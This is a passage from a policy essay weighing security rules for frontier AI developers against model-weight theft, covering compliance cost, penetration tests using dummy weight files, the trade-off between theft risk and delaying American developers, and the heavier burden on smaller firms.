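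Cost is a serious objection to security rules, partly because nobody knows how well the more expensive measures work. A law requiring a long list of controls could make companies spend heavily on the wrong ones. Regulators could instead require regular tests in which outside specialists try to copy a dummy file the size of a model's weights. The testers would not have a state's full resources, but they would measure how well a company's defenses work rather than whether its paperwork is complete.

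The objection that security rules would delay American developers is harder to dismiss. A common rule keeps developers that improve their security from falling behind domestic rivals that don't, but it doesn't bind developers in China. If a theft has a 10 percent chance of wiping out a six-month American lead, preventing it saves an expected 0.6 months. A rule that delayed every American model by two months would then shorten the lead by more than it protected. Supporters need to show that the delay would be short, that theft is much more likely, or that preventing harm to the public justifies the delay.

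Large companies would also find the rules easier to afford. A fixed cost of $100 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 20 percent for one with sales of $500 million. The state laws' revenue threshold exempts small developers, including any that build a dangerous model. A better rule would apply to any model above a set level of capability and let smaller developers rent computing clusters that already meet the standard. Those developers would then depend more on the large cloud companies, some of which compete with them.
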